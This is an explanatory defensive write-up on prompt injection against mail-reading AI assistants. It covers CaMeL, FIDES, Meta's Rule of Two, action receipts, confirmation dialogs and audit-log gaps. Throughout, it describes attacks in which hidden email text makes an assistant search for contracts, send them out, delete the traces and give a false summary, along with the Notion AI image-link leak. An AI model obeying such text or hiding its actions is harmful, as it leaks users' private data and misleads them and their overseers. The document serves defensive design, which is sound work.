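| Chance that a theft becomes public | Chance of silence after 1,000 thefts | Probability of 1,000 thefts, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 27% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 48% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Dana would not report a theft that her summary left out, and a company that discovered one might not publish it. But concealment was far from perfect in tests, so 1,000 thefts would probably leave some sent copies or odd summaries for users to find. The thefts may also not be independent. If one well-made email caused them all and hid its effects equally well from every victim, the lack of reports would be weaker evidence than the table suggests.

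Attempts are easier to observe than thefts. An assistant can leave its actions out of Dana's summary, but her mail filter still examines the stranger's message before the assistant does. A mass campaign to steal data would probably reach some customers of Microsoft, Proofpoint, Barracuda or Sublime. The real messages these companies have described were mostly meant to fool filters or support ordinary fraud.

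This is fair evidence against large-scale theft by recognisable injections. It is much weaker evidence about a single, plainly worded email sent to one chosen company, because a filter cannot count an attack it does not recognise, such as the EchoLeak email.

Anyone could download and inspect postmark-mcp, the package that secretly copied users' mail, but a hostile email sits in a private mailbox, where the assistant may delete it.

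Mail providers could settle much of the question with data they may already have. They could publish how many messages per million contain instructions for assistants, and how many of those an assistant then read. They could also compare how often assistants sent mail to unfamiliar addresses after reading such a message with how often they did so during similar requests without one. If the rates were equal, the attempts were probably failing. If the rate was higher after reading such messages, the difference would give an estimate of how many attempts succeeded. This comparison would require logs of both the content that agents read and their tool calls, which Underhill recommends keeping.

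It would still miss hostile messages that no detector had flagged. To find those, a provider could examine every case in which a user asked for a summary and the assistant then emailed an outsider. A request for a summary, like Dana's, gives an assistant no reason to send anything, so there should be few innocent cases to sort through.

Researchers without access to a provider's records could set up decoy mailboxes with working assistants and put a unique, unused password in each. If someone tried one of these passwords, the researchers would know that data had left the mailbox, even if the assistant's summary didn't mention it. The decoys would catch only attackers who emailed them, so they would need to resemble accounts that criminals already target, such as those of financial controllers.

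## Limiting what a mail-reading assistant can do

Filters and training make an assistant less likely to obey a stranger's email, but attackers who adapt to them still get through. Designers can instead assume that the model will sometimes obey, and limit what it can do. Dana's assistant would still receive the stranger's instruction and might try to follow it, but the software would give it no way to send her contracts out.

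Under least privilege, an old principle in computer security, a program should have only the permissions its current task requires. Dana's assistant violates this principle because it can send and delete mail even when she only wants her morning summary. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

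### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the lethal trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Unlike Willison's trifecta, the rule also covers an assistant that marks a deadline email as read, because marking an email changes something.

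Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical mail assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, it could work without real private data, or it could send mail only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. Dana could hardly use an assistant that ignores new customers, and one without access to her private mail would have nothing to summarise, so her practical choice is to limit what the assistant can do after it reads her mail.

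An agent may also switch from one permitted pair to another during a session, as long as no attack could complete all its steps. For example, it could browse the web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) enforces a similar rule with ordinary software. In its example company, an agent that is allowed to read the database automatically loses permission to send external email and make web requests.

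### Removing tools and outgoing requests

The simplest limit is to withhold a tool. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes three settings in the company's own software for connecting assistants to Proton mail accounts. The read-only setting provides no tool that can change mail or files. The "organise" setting adds filing, labelling and drafting, and only the full setting adds sending. In the first two, the assistant never receives the send tool, so it cannot send mail through this software even if it follows an injected instruction.

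Withholding the send tool stops only one way Dana's contracts could leak. Each restriction below stops a different part of the attack.

| Restriction | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No send tool during summaries | Forwarding the contracts by email | Leaks through links, images, web requests and calendar invitations |
| No automatic images | Leaks that start when the answer appears on the screen | Links that Dana clicks; pages that the assistant fetches |
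| No web addresses written by the model | Private text inside an address | Leaks through the choice among existing addresses |
| Recipients limited to known contacts | Mail to an unfamiliar address | Misleading mail to colleagues; theft by a known contact |
| No tools for deleting mail or changing settings | Erased traces and new forwarding rules | The leak itself |

A mail summary doesn't need pictures, so Dana would lose little from a complete ban on images. The ban is also safer than a list of allowed sites, because researchers have repeatedly bypassed such lists.

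Web addresses are harder to do without, because a summary may need to include a meeting or document link. Meta suggests that an agent open only addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones it has constructed. The ZombieAgent attack got past a similar rule by spelling out a secret through a series of ready-made addresses. The software could limit this by allowing only a few requests, or none while the assistant is summarising mail.

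To summarise twelve messages, Dana's assistant needs only to read them and display the result. The software could switch off every other function until she asks for something that requires it, without affecting her morning summary.

### Limiting recipients

When Dana wants the assistant to send mail, the software can still restrict who receives it. Considus's software records where each address first appeared. The assistant can write to an address from the header of a message, such as the sender's, but not to one that has appeared only in the body or an attachment. The user can add exceptions in a settings file that the assistant cannot edit.

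This rule stops an attack in which the hidden text names a separate address for the stolen mail. However, it permits a stranger's address as soon as their first email arrives, so the assistant could still follow a hidden instruction to send the contracts back to the sender. Limiting the assistant to people Dana has written to before would prevent this, although she would then have to approve her first reply to each new customer.

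*AgentRedBench* (2026), a set of attacks on assistants connected to office services, includes an "urgent" email that asks for confirmation to be sent to a different address. The paper recommends that software tie each reply to the original sender, so the model cannot take a new address from the text. This keeps the reply from being diverted when the message comes from someone Dana trusts, but if the attacker sent the message, the reply goes straight to them. It also doesn't stop another of the paper's attacks, in which the recipient is correct but the attacker dictates part of the reply.

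Mail that stays inside the company can also do harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an internal message that asks a colleague to approve a risky action or ignore an alert. The colleague would have good reason to believe the message because it would come from Dana's address.

Recipient limits can also block many legitimate emails. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a rule that flagged an email if the agent had searched its memory before sending it and the recipient was outside the organisation. Agents using two models sent 129 legitimate emails to clients, suppliers and auditors, and the rule flagged 58 of them (45%). A list of known contacts would probably do better, because it would include regular clients outside the company.

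### Fixing the plan before reading the mail

A plan can give each request its own permissions instead of applying the same tool restrictions to every request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger any consequential action. They recommend three of these for mail assistants.

In plan-then-execute, the assistant chooses its actions from the user's request before it opens any mail. For Dana's summary, the plan would be to read the new messages and report on them. The stranger's message could not add a search for contracts or a send step, because the list of actions would already be complete. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a mail assistant to lose little usefulness this way, since the actions it should take rarely depend on the contents of a message.

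The details of a planned action can still depend on the mail. If Dana asks for a reply to the stranger, the plan includes searching her mailbox and sending the reply. Hidden text in the stranger's message could make the model search for more than it needs and put the results in the reply, perhaps in invisible characters.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023, keeps the model that reads mail away from the tools. A privileged model receives Dana's request, plans the work and calls tools, but never sees the content of a message. A quarantined model reads the messages and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as "summary 1", and the privileged model can have the software display "summary 1" without reading its text.

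The pattern still has a weakness. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows its original plan and sends the document to the attacker.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described this weakness in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a paper from Google DeepMind, and proposed a system named CaMeL to fix it. It takes the third approach recommended for mail, code-then-execute, in which the plan is a computer program. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

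1. The privileged model sees the request and descriptions of the tools, but no mail. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the last email.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a value in the required format, here an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
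5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. It sends the reminder if the policy treats the recipient as trusted, and otherwise asks the user.

CaMeL calls the labels capabilities, but they differ from Hardy's capabilities, which were tokens that gave a program permission to use a file. The quarantined model cannot change the labels, because the interpreter keeps them outside the text that any model writes.

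When a value *v* is computed from *v*₁ to *vₙ*, only people who may read all of them may read the result:

readers(*v*) = readers(*v*₁) ∩ readers(*v*₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(*vₙ*)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies the same rule in a similar system. For example, Alex asks an agent to answer two emails, one from Priya with unpublished sales figures and one from Marco, who is curious about them. Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco may read the second. Only Alex may read both, so only Alex may read a reply based on both, and the agent cannot send it to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the agent could send him the reply without approval.

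### Dana's mail under CaMeL

For Dana's summary, the privileged model might write this simplified program:

```
messages = get_new_messages()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", messages)
show_to_user(summary)
```

The summary inherits labels from all twelve messages, so its origins include the stranger. If Dana is the only recipient the messages have in common, she is also the summary's only permitted reader. The program's last line shows the summary to her, so the policy allows that step. The stranger's instruction reaches the quarantined model, but that model has no tools, and the program contains no step that searches for contracts, sends mail or deletes anything.

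Suppose that Dana instead asks the assistant to send a contract to Lee, a client whose address is in the new mail. The program now needs a send step:

```
address = quarantined_model("Find Lee's address", messages)
contract = find_file("Lee contract")
send_email(address, contract)
```

The stranger's message makes the quarantined model return the stranger's address. When the interpreter reaches the last line, it detects that the address came from untrusted mail, that it is not on Dana's list of trusted recipients, and that its owner is not permitted to read the contract. It blocks the email or prompts Dana for approval first. If the model had returned Lee's real address, and Dana's policy listed Lee as trusted, the email would have been sent without prompting her.

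In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the fixed program could stop most attacks by itself. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examined 144 combinations of a task and an attack. In 97, the attack needed actions that would never appear in a program for the user's task. In the other 47, as in Lee's case, the program could contain everything the attacker needed, so labels were still needed.

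The fixed program also failed unexpectedly on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the text in the file could determine which tool ran. Two attacks succeeded this way when the label policies were switched off. Dana would create the same problem by telling her assistant to follow any instructions in an email.

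### The cost in completed tasks

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that most failures happened because the agent had to commit to its steps before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a message and finds that it needs another document can look for it. Under CaMeL, the agent can do so only if the privileged model anticipated the need when it wrote the program.

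Label policies cause further losses by blocking legitimate actions. The table combines results from Peters-Gill and colleagues and Garby and colleagues with those from two papers about competing designs, *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). The last paper tested a policy from FIDES, a related system that also labels data, rather than CaMeL.

| Source | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
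|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | CaMeL without label policies | 0.2%, down from 12.9% | 21.6 points fewer than without CaMeL |
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL with label policies | None | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL, adapted for the test | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | FIDES policy | Below 1% | 33.2% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences because they come from different models and tasks. Even the two figures from Peters-Gill and colleagues come from different benchmarks. The 21.6-point loss they measured comes from the fixed program alone, since they used no label policies. In the banking test, switching on the policies roughly halved the number of tasks that CaMeL completed.

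Researchers who promote a competing design also have little reason to tune CaMeL carefully. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks, more than twice the rate in the *SecureClaw* test. SecureClaw completed 59 of the same 97 tasks but did not block every attack.

More capable models lose less with CaMeL. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, lost 13.4 points on average. They also had less to gain, because without CaMeL the benchmark's attacks never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked on Fable 5 only 1.5% of the time. However, tests with fixed attacks like these can badly underestimate what an adaptive attacker achieves.

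A fixed program should rarely interfere with Dana's morning summary, because a summary always needs the same steps. None of these figures can predict how much it would interfere, since the benchmarks include payments, bookings and industrial maintenance, in which one result often determines the next step.

### Later designs

CaMeL protects a single agent, but many products now divide the work among several. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how a hidden instruction can pass from one agent to another even when all of them use CaMeL. In their example, one agent read job applicants' records from a database, a coordinating agent had them summarised, and a third agent was to email the summary to a colleague. The coordinator included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as its user's words. The third agent therefore followed an instruction hidden in the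 database and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider as well. PromptArmor's attack on Agent Builder had passed between agents in much the same way.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent the instruction and the data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack in their benchmark succeeded against it, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

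Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's labels. A program can reveal a secret by skipping a step. Suppose it marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark if the balance is low. CaMeL changes the mark's label only if the removal step runs. When the balance is high, that step does not run, so the mark keeps its public label even though it reveals the high balance. A stranger cannot write such a program into Dana's assistant, because the privileged model that writes the programs never sees the mail, but that model could write one by accident.

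Their own system has a computer-checked proof that this kind of gap cannot occur, as long as developers label the sources correctly. An agent built on it blocked all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. It did this partly by letting a program declare a piece of untrusted data acceptable, in a step that a reviewer can find and check.

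Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, try to find problems before the program runs. They convert the program into a map of every path it could take and check each path against a set of rules. One rule is that the agent must never send a direct message to an untrusted recipient. If a path breaks a rule, the software describes that path to the privileged model, which can repair the program before any tool has run. The rules can also cover the order of events. For example, a rule could require a mail assistant to notify the user after it sends any message.

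Designers can also give the privileged model the policies in advance. Prudentia, the planner in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), takes them into account when it chooses its steps. It completed more tasks and needed less human approval than earlier designs that enforced the same policies without giving them to the planner.

Fixed programs become unwieldy when an agent operates a whole computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), programs for such agents averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo. An attacker can't add new branches, but can influence which path the program takes at any branch that depends on untrusted content. An assistant with a few specific mail tools is much easier to protect.

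### Products that use labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, which is closer to how most assistants already work. The model can still choose its next step after seeing a result, but software tracks labels on the text and checks them before each important action. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark used to test it. Its extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3% when the checks were switched off.

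On May 20, 2026, Microsoft announced that it had added FIDES to Agent Framework, its software kit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). The kit includes a sample program that protects an email agent. FIDES gives each piece of content one label for whether it is trusted and another for how private it is. By default, the main model sees only a reference to untrusted text, while a quarantined model without tools reads the text. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental support for FIDES in Copilot CLI, a programming assistant. These tools are for developers and are not features of Outlook or Microsoft 365 Copilot.

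Labels can cover links as well as email. Microsoft suggests treating a link to any site not on an approved list as a public channel. A policy against putting private data into public channels would then stop a link containing Dana's contract, just as it would stop an email sending the contract to a stranger.

Agent Framework's version is still experimental, and Microsoft lists several limitations. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats its output as trusted and public, so one omission can remove the protection. The labels can also be too strict. Once untrusted text has entered the model's context, everything that follows counts as untrusted unless the software explicitly removes the text. If Dana's assistant read the stranger's email directly and its send tool refused untrusted contexts, it could not send even a note to a colleague in that session without her approval.

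### Why the summary can still be false

These designs restrict the assistant's actions, but it can write a false summary without taking a forbidden action. Under CaMeL, the quarantined model reads the stranger's message and writes Dana's summary, so the stranger may still influence every line of it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can control what such a model writes. In the test of two emails with different summaries, hidden text replaced an invoice's real amount with €46,200. CaMeL would label that figure as coming from the email but still show it to the user, who is allowed to read it.

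Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL checks the data going into tools but not the assistant's final answer. They propose scanning each answer for suspicious text, which would add another filter for attackers to get around. Meta likewise says its Rule of Two does not prevent misinformation in an agent's response.

A fixed program with no step for sending or deleting mail removes one reason for a false summary, because the assistant has no secret action to hide. A stranger's email can still make the summary misleading, for example by causing it to leave out a deadline.

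Designers can limit how far such a lie spreads by adapting map-reduce, another pattern from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, in which a separate copy of the model processes each document. For Dana's mail, twelve copies could each summarise one message, and ordinary software could list the summaries beside the real senders and subjects. The stranger could then falsify only the summary of their own message, and the other eleven would still appear, including the one about the deadline. The copy that read the stranger's message would also have no other mail to leak through a link or an image.

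The protection weakens if another model combines the twelve entries into a single paragraph, because that model would read text the stranger may have dictated. Ranking the messages by urgency is a similar problem, because the stranger could make one message look more important than it is. To keep the protection, Dana would have to accept a plain list that does not connect related messages.

### Whether a useful assistant needs all three abilities

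An obvious objection to these limits is that people want a mail assistant because it reads what strangers write, knows their private affairs and acts on both. For example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect users to ask a mail assistant to answer an email with whatever information its sender wants, using the user's recent mail. This requires untrusted text, private data and the ability to send, all at once. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that the freedom to specify a task step by step is highly desirable, but also makes it unclear where to apply the usual security mechanisms. Meta concedes that some of the most popular uses will be hard to fit into its rule.

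Labels cannot help when the user has deliberately told the agent to follow someone else's text. Both successful attacks on the agent built by Garby and colleagues worked this way. The user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Because the agent was doing what the user had asked, the software would have had to refuse every payment based on that file, including the genuine one, to stop the attack.

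But most requests do not need the full combination. The assistant can summarize Dana's mail without being able to send any, and it can tell a colleague that she will be late without reading mail from strangers. The software can turn on the send tool for a single request, take the recipient from Dana's own words, and turn the tool off afterwards. When she asks for a reply that draws on her private mail, the software can show her the message before sending it. She would lose some convenience only on those replies, so the objection is a poor reason to leave every tool on all day.

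The objection is stronger for agents that answer the public without an employee's request, such as the customer-service agent that Sharbat attacked. Such an agent reads a stranger's message, consults private records and sends a reply, and requiring an employee to approve each reply would defeat its purpose. Labels for permitted readers suit this case better than a ban on sending. If each record were labeled with its customer as the only permitted outside reader, the agent could answer customers' questions about their own accounts but could not send their records to anyone else outside the business. The business would still have to verify that the person writing was the customer.

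## Records and confirmations that do not depend on the assistant's word

Limiting an assistant's tools reduces what it can do if it is deceived, but Dana still can't rely on its summary to find out what it did. She needs a record that the model did not write. Ordinary software can provide one because it carries out every action the model requests, and it can record each action correctly even if the model's summary is wrong.

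### Receipts from the software that runs the tools

An action receipt is a record of one tool call, written by the software that ran it. Suppose the assistant has stolen Dana's contracts and its summary is "Nothing needs your attention this morning." Beside that summary, her mail program could show these receipts:

| Time | Action | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:02 | Read 12 new messages | – | – |
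| 8:02 | Searched all mail for "contract" and opened 3 messages | – | – |
| 8:03 | Sent an email | An outside address, first seen today | 3 contracts |
| 8:03 | Moved the sent copy to Trash | – | – |
| 8:03 | Moved a message from the same outside address to Trash | – | – |

Dana had asked only for a summary, so she would probably notice the third line. The receipts would show her within minutes which contracts had been sent and where, though they would not get the contracts back. She could also find the stranger's message in Trash.

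A receipt for an assistant's action must take the recipient and content from the tool call itself, not from the model's description of it. The software has to store receipts outside the mailbox, where the assistant has no tool to change them, and display them in a part of the screen where the model cannot write. Otherwise, an injected instruction could make the model add a reassuring fake receipt to its answer. Some words in a real receipt still come from strangers, such as a file name like "routine backup", so the software should supply the description of each action and mark everything else as a quotation.

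*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system of this kind called NabaOS. Each receipt contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a few facts taken from them, such as the senders' names. It also contains hashes of the tool's input and output. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives, so the model cannot forge a receipt.

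NabaOS then compares the model's answer with the receipts. If the answer reports no search results but the receipt records three, the software flags the contradiction. Basu tested this on 1,800 prepared answers, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 91.3% of false claims that nothing had been found, and it wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error were equally common and their separate rates average 87%.

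Dana's main problem is that the answer left out an action, and none of the six types was an omission of that kind. The software can detect a receipt that the answer never mentions. But an honest summary also leaves out most of the assistant's tool calls, so a warning about every omission would be useless. Warnings limited to unmentioned actions that sent, deleted or changed something would be rarer and more helpful.

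Dana would also need more readable receipts than Basu's. Someone who already has a copy of a message can use a hash to confirm that the assistant sent it, but Dana could not read a recipient's address from the hash. Receipts with the full text of outgoing mail would solve this, but they would create another store of private mail to protect.

### Who should sign

The stranger in Dana's case controls only some of the text that the model reads. The software that runs the tools does not follow instructions in an email, so its receipts remain reliable even when the model follows the stranger's instruction. The receipts may not be reliable if the assistant can run programs on the same computer as that software, because it might be able to access the signing key or the stored receipts.

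*Epistemic Guard* (2026) moves the signing to a separate program that sits between the agent and its tools. Its receipts also distinguish a call the software rejected before running from one that ran and failed. If the send call in Dana's case had been rejected, nothing would have left, but if it had run and failed, she would have to check whether the message went out anyway.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a system, Sello, that does not rely on trusting even the company that runs the agent, since that company could rewrite its own logs. The service that receives a request from the agent signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Dana's mail provider, for instance, would sign a receipt for the message to the stranger, and neither the assistant nor its maker could suppress that receipt.

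The service must be honest and willing to take part, and Figuera acknowledges that services have no reason to issue such receipts today. An agent that contacts only services outside the scheme leaves no receipts. Leaks through images and web requests may therefore leave none, because the receiving service may be the attacker's own server. Sello would be most useful for actions that pass through a company Dana already trusts, such as sending mail.

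### Where each kind of leak leaves a trace

Receipts for tool calls would not cover every leak. The table lists six leak routes and the four records that might contain evidence of them. A saved memory sends nothing by itself, but it can make the assistant send a later message to the wrong person.

| Route | Summary | Activity trace | Mailbox | Provider's or employer's logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
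| Mail tool | Only if the model mentions it | The send call and its recipient | The sent copy, until the assistant deletes it | The mail server's message trace |
| Link | The link, perhaps behind harmless words | Nothing about the click | Nothing | The employer's network log |
| Image | A broken or invisible image | Nothing about the request | Nothing | The employer's network log, perhaps as a visit to a trusted site |
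| Page fetched by the provider | Only if the model mentions it | The visit, if the interface lists it | Nothing | The provider's log |
| Forwarding rule | Only if the model mentions it | The call that created the rule | The rule, unless the attacker has hidden it | The list of rules; the message trace |
| Saved memory | Only if the model mentions it | The call that saved it, if saving is a tool call | Nothing | The provider's record of stored memories |

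The activity trace misses links and images because the program that displays the answer, not the software that runs the tools, requests their addresses. A complete record would need a second source. The display program could log every outside address it loads and show Dana the text in each one.

An employer's network log is a weak check because it usually shows which server the browser contacted but not the rest of the address, which the browser encrypts.

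### What a confirmation has to show

Unlike a receipt, which tells Dana about an action afterward, a confirmation gives her a chance to stop it. OpenAI's stated aim for ChatGPT is that risky actions and transmissions "should not happen silently or without appropriate safeguards" (*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, 2026).

Before an email goes out, the dialog should show the recipient's full address, whether Dana has written to it before, the text and every attachment. For a web request, it should show the site and the private text that would go there. As with receipts, the software must take these details from the call it is about to run. If the model could write the question, the dialog might read "Send the documents to the archive?", and Dana might well agree. Once Dana approves a call, the software must run exactly that call and request approval again if the model changes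 anything.

Showing what prompted the action would also help. Dana asked for a summary, so she would have a strong reason to refuse if the dialog showed that the assistant asked to send three contracts after reading a stranger's message. Software cannot always determine the cause, but a system that labels data by origin, such as CaMeL, can at least identify where the recipient's address came from.

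### Notion AI

A flaw in Notion AI, the assistant in a popular program for notes and documents, shows why an assistant must ask the user to confirm an action before it has any effect. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a user who uploaded a job applicant's CV and asked the assistant to update a document that tracked candidates. Hidden instructions in the CV made the assistant collect the tracking document's text, add it to a web address on PromptArmor's server, and insert that address into the document as an image.

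Notion then asked the user whether to trust the outside site. The dialog showed the address with the stolen text in it, which was enough for an attentive user to refuse. But refusing could not prevent the leak, because Notion had already saved the edit and the user's browser had requested the image as soon as it appeared in the document. The salary expectations, comments on candidates and internal hiring goals had reached PromptArmor's server before the user could answer.

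The drafting assistant in Notion's mail program could also leak data through images in a draft. It could apparently read only documents the user had mentioned in the request, so an attacker could have obtained less from it.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on December 24, 2025, through HackerOne, a company that handles such reports for others. Five days later, the report was closed as not applicable. PromptArmor published its findings on January 7, 2026, and Notion, which had not seen the report until then, deployed a fix for the document edits that night.

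A developer can avoid this mistake by keeping the proposed edit out of the document until the user approves it, and by not loading external images in the preview. Otherwise the preview can leak data before the user decides.

### Why people approve by habit

Even a well-timed dialog fails if people click "approve" without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

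The best figures on how carefully people review permission requests come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone does not show that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

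Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers added very little to the automated check. The check had also blocked 137 of the 143 commands they refused, so they caught only six of the 116 it missed. Requiring approval from both a person and the check would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The experiment covered only dangerous commands, so it does not measure how often the check would block harmless ones.

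Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and programming commands are harder to read than an email address, so Dana might do better than they did if her assistant asked about a message to a stranger. But if it asked about every reply, she would see dozens of nearly identical dialogs a day, and the testers did worst under that condition.

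People seem to pay more attention when asked to approve a whole plan than a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans before answering, but it does not measure how well they spot attacks, because many of the rejected plans were probably just not what the user wanted. Dana might likewise give more thought to one question about a set of replies than to a separate question about each.

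The simplest way to keep Dana's attention is to ask her for confirmation less often. An assistant that has no send tool while summarizing never needs to ask about sending, and a message to a regular contact may not need a dialog unless it contains something unusual. If she can easily undo an action, a receipt may be enough.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotions. The recommended response is to show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotions rather than delete them. The user then only has to decide about the newsletters, and can recover any message archived by mistake.

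### Audit logs and the Copilot gap

An employer can use an audit log to reconstruct what an assistant did if the log is complete. The log for Microsoft 365 Copilot was incomplete for at least a year, because asking Copilot for a summary without a link could leave the log empty.

Zack Korman found the gap by accident in July 2025 while working on a product at Pistachio. He was trying to produce log entries for a test and noticed that some were missing. Honest users could therefore have caused gaps without meaning to. Michael Bargury had made his earlier disclosure publicly, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*.

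By Korman's account, Copilot's behaviour changed within a week of his report, while Microsoft still listed the problem as one it was trying to reproduce. The company finished the fix in August but declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw. Its first reason was that customers did not have to do anything to receive the fix. After Korman pointed out that this contradicted its published policy, Microsoft said it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". On August 14 it told him that it had no plans to inform customers.

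This decision affects investigations of older incidents. Copilot may have accessed a file before August 18, 2025 even if an employer finds no entry for it, and many employers would not know this.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) repeated Korman's test after the fix, asking Copilot to summarize a file without linking or referring to it. The log now listed the files Copilot had consulted. This confirms the fix for one wording of the request but does not rule out other ways an entry might go missing.

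Datadog Security Labs found another gap in Microsoft's logs, in Copilot Studio. Some administrative changes to agents produced no log events, although Microsoft's documentation listed those changes as logged. A customer can find such gaps only by performing an action and checking whether it appears in the log, as both Korman and Datadog did.

### What investigators can learn from the logs

TechInformed reports that, under Microsoft's guide to investigating AI incidents, investigators use the audit log to build a timeline and to list the emails, files and calendar items that Copilot consulted. From that list, they estimate how much data an attack could have exposed. Even a complete log doesn't include the text of requests, answers and stored memories, which investigators must look up in separate tools.

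An entry can also contain clues to the cause. According to Microsoft's documentation, the log's injection flag applies to each file or email separately, so an investigator can use it to find the hostile message if a detector recognised it. Another field shows whether Copilot searched the web for its answer.

To find out whether a summary was false, an investigator has to compare it with what the assistant did. Office 365 for IT Pros found that Microsoft stores a record of each Copilot conversation in the user's mailbox for legal and compliance purposes. The record listed the files Copilot had consulted and included its full answer in an easily decoded form. With this record, Dana's employer could discover that the assistant had opened three contracts and mentioned none of them.

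Keeping such detailed records also creates a legal risk. The law firm Redgrave has warned that a court could require a company to hand over files merely because Copilot briefly opened them while looking for an answer.

Administrators read these logs through a Microsoft portal, but a large company produces too many entries for them to check one by one. If 1,000 employees each asked for a summary every morning, and each summary produced 15 entries, the company would collect 15,000 entries a morning. A single theft might account for three of them.

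Software therefore has to choose what people see. It could show an administrator the cases where someone asked for a summary and the assistant then sent mail to an outsider. For Dana, it could combine all the reading into one line, as in the receipts above, and list each outgoing message separately. The software should select by type of action and not by the model's assessment of importance, because an injected instruction could influence that assessment.

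### Warnings from the assistant

The assistant may also notice the stranger's instruction and tell Dana about it. This warning is valuable because it identifies the hostile message, which a receipt may not do, and reaches her without an administrator having to search a log.

Developers do not always ask their models to tell users about hidden instructions. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should ignore instructions in tool results that are clearly unrelated to the task. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. In one example, a web page tells AI models to include a certain link in their answers, and the correct response leaves the link out. If Dana's assistant handled the stranger's email the same way, her contracts would be safe, but she would not learn that anyone had tried to steal them.

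Google lists user notices, confirmations and filters among Gemini's defences. The software around the model can issue the notices, so they need not depend on what the model writes.

When a request asks for warnings, models differ widely in how often they give them. In the test by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, Llama reported about 90% of the attacks and SecAlign about 55%. Neither model obeyed any of the attacks, so these figures can't be used to predict how often an assistant would warn its user after obeying one. Every test email contained an attack, so the test also could not measure false alarms.

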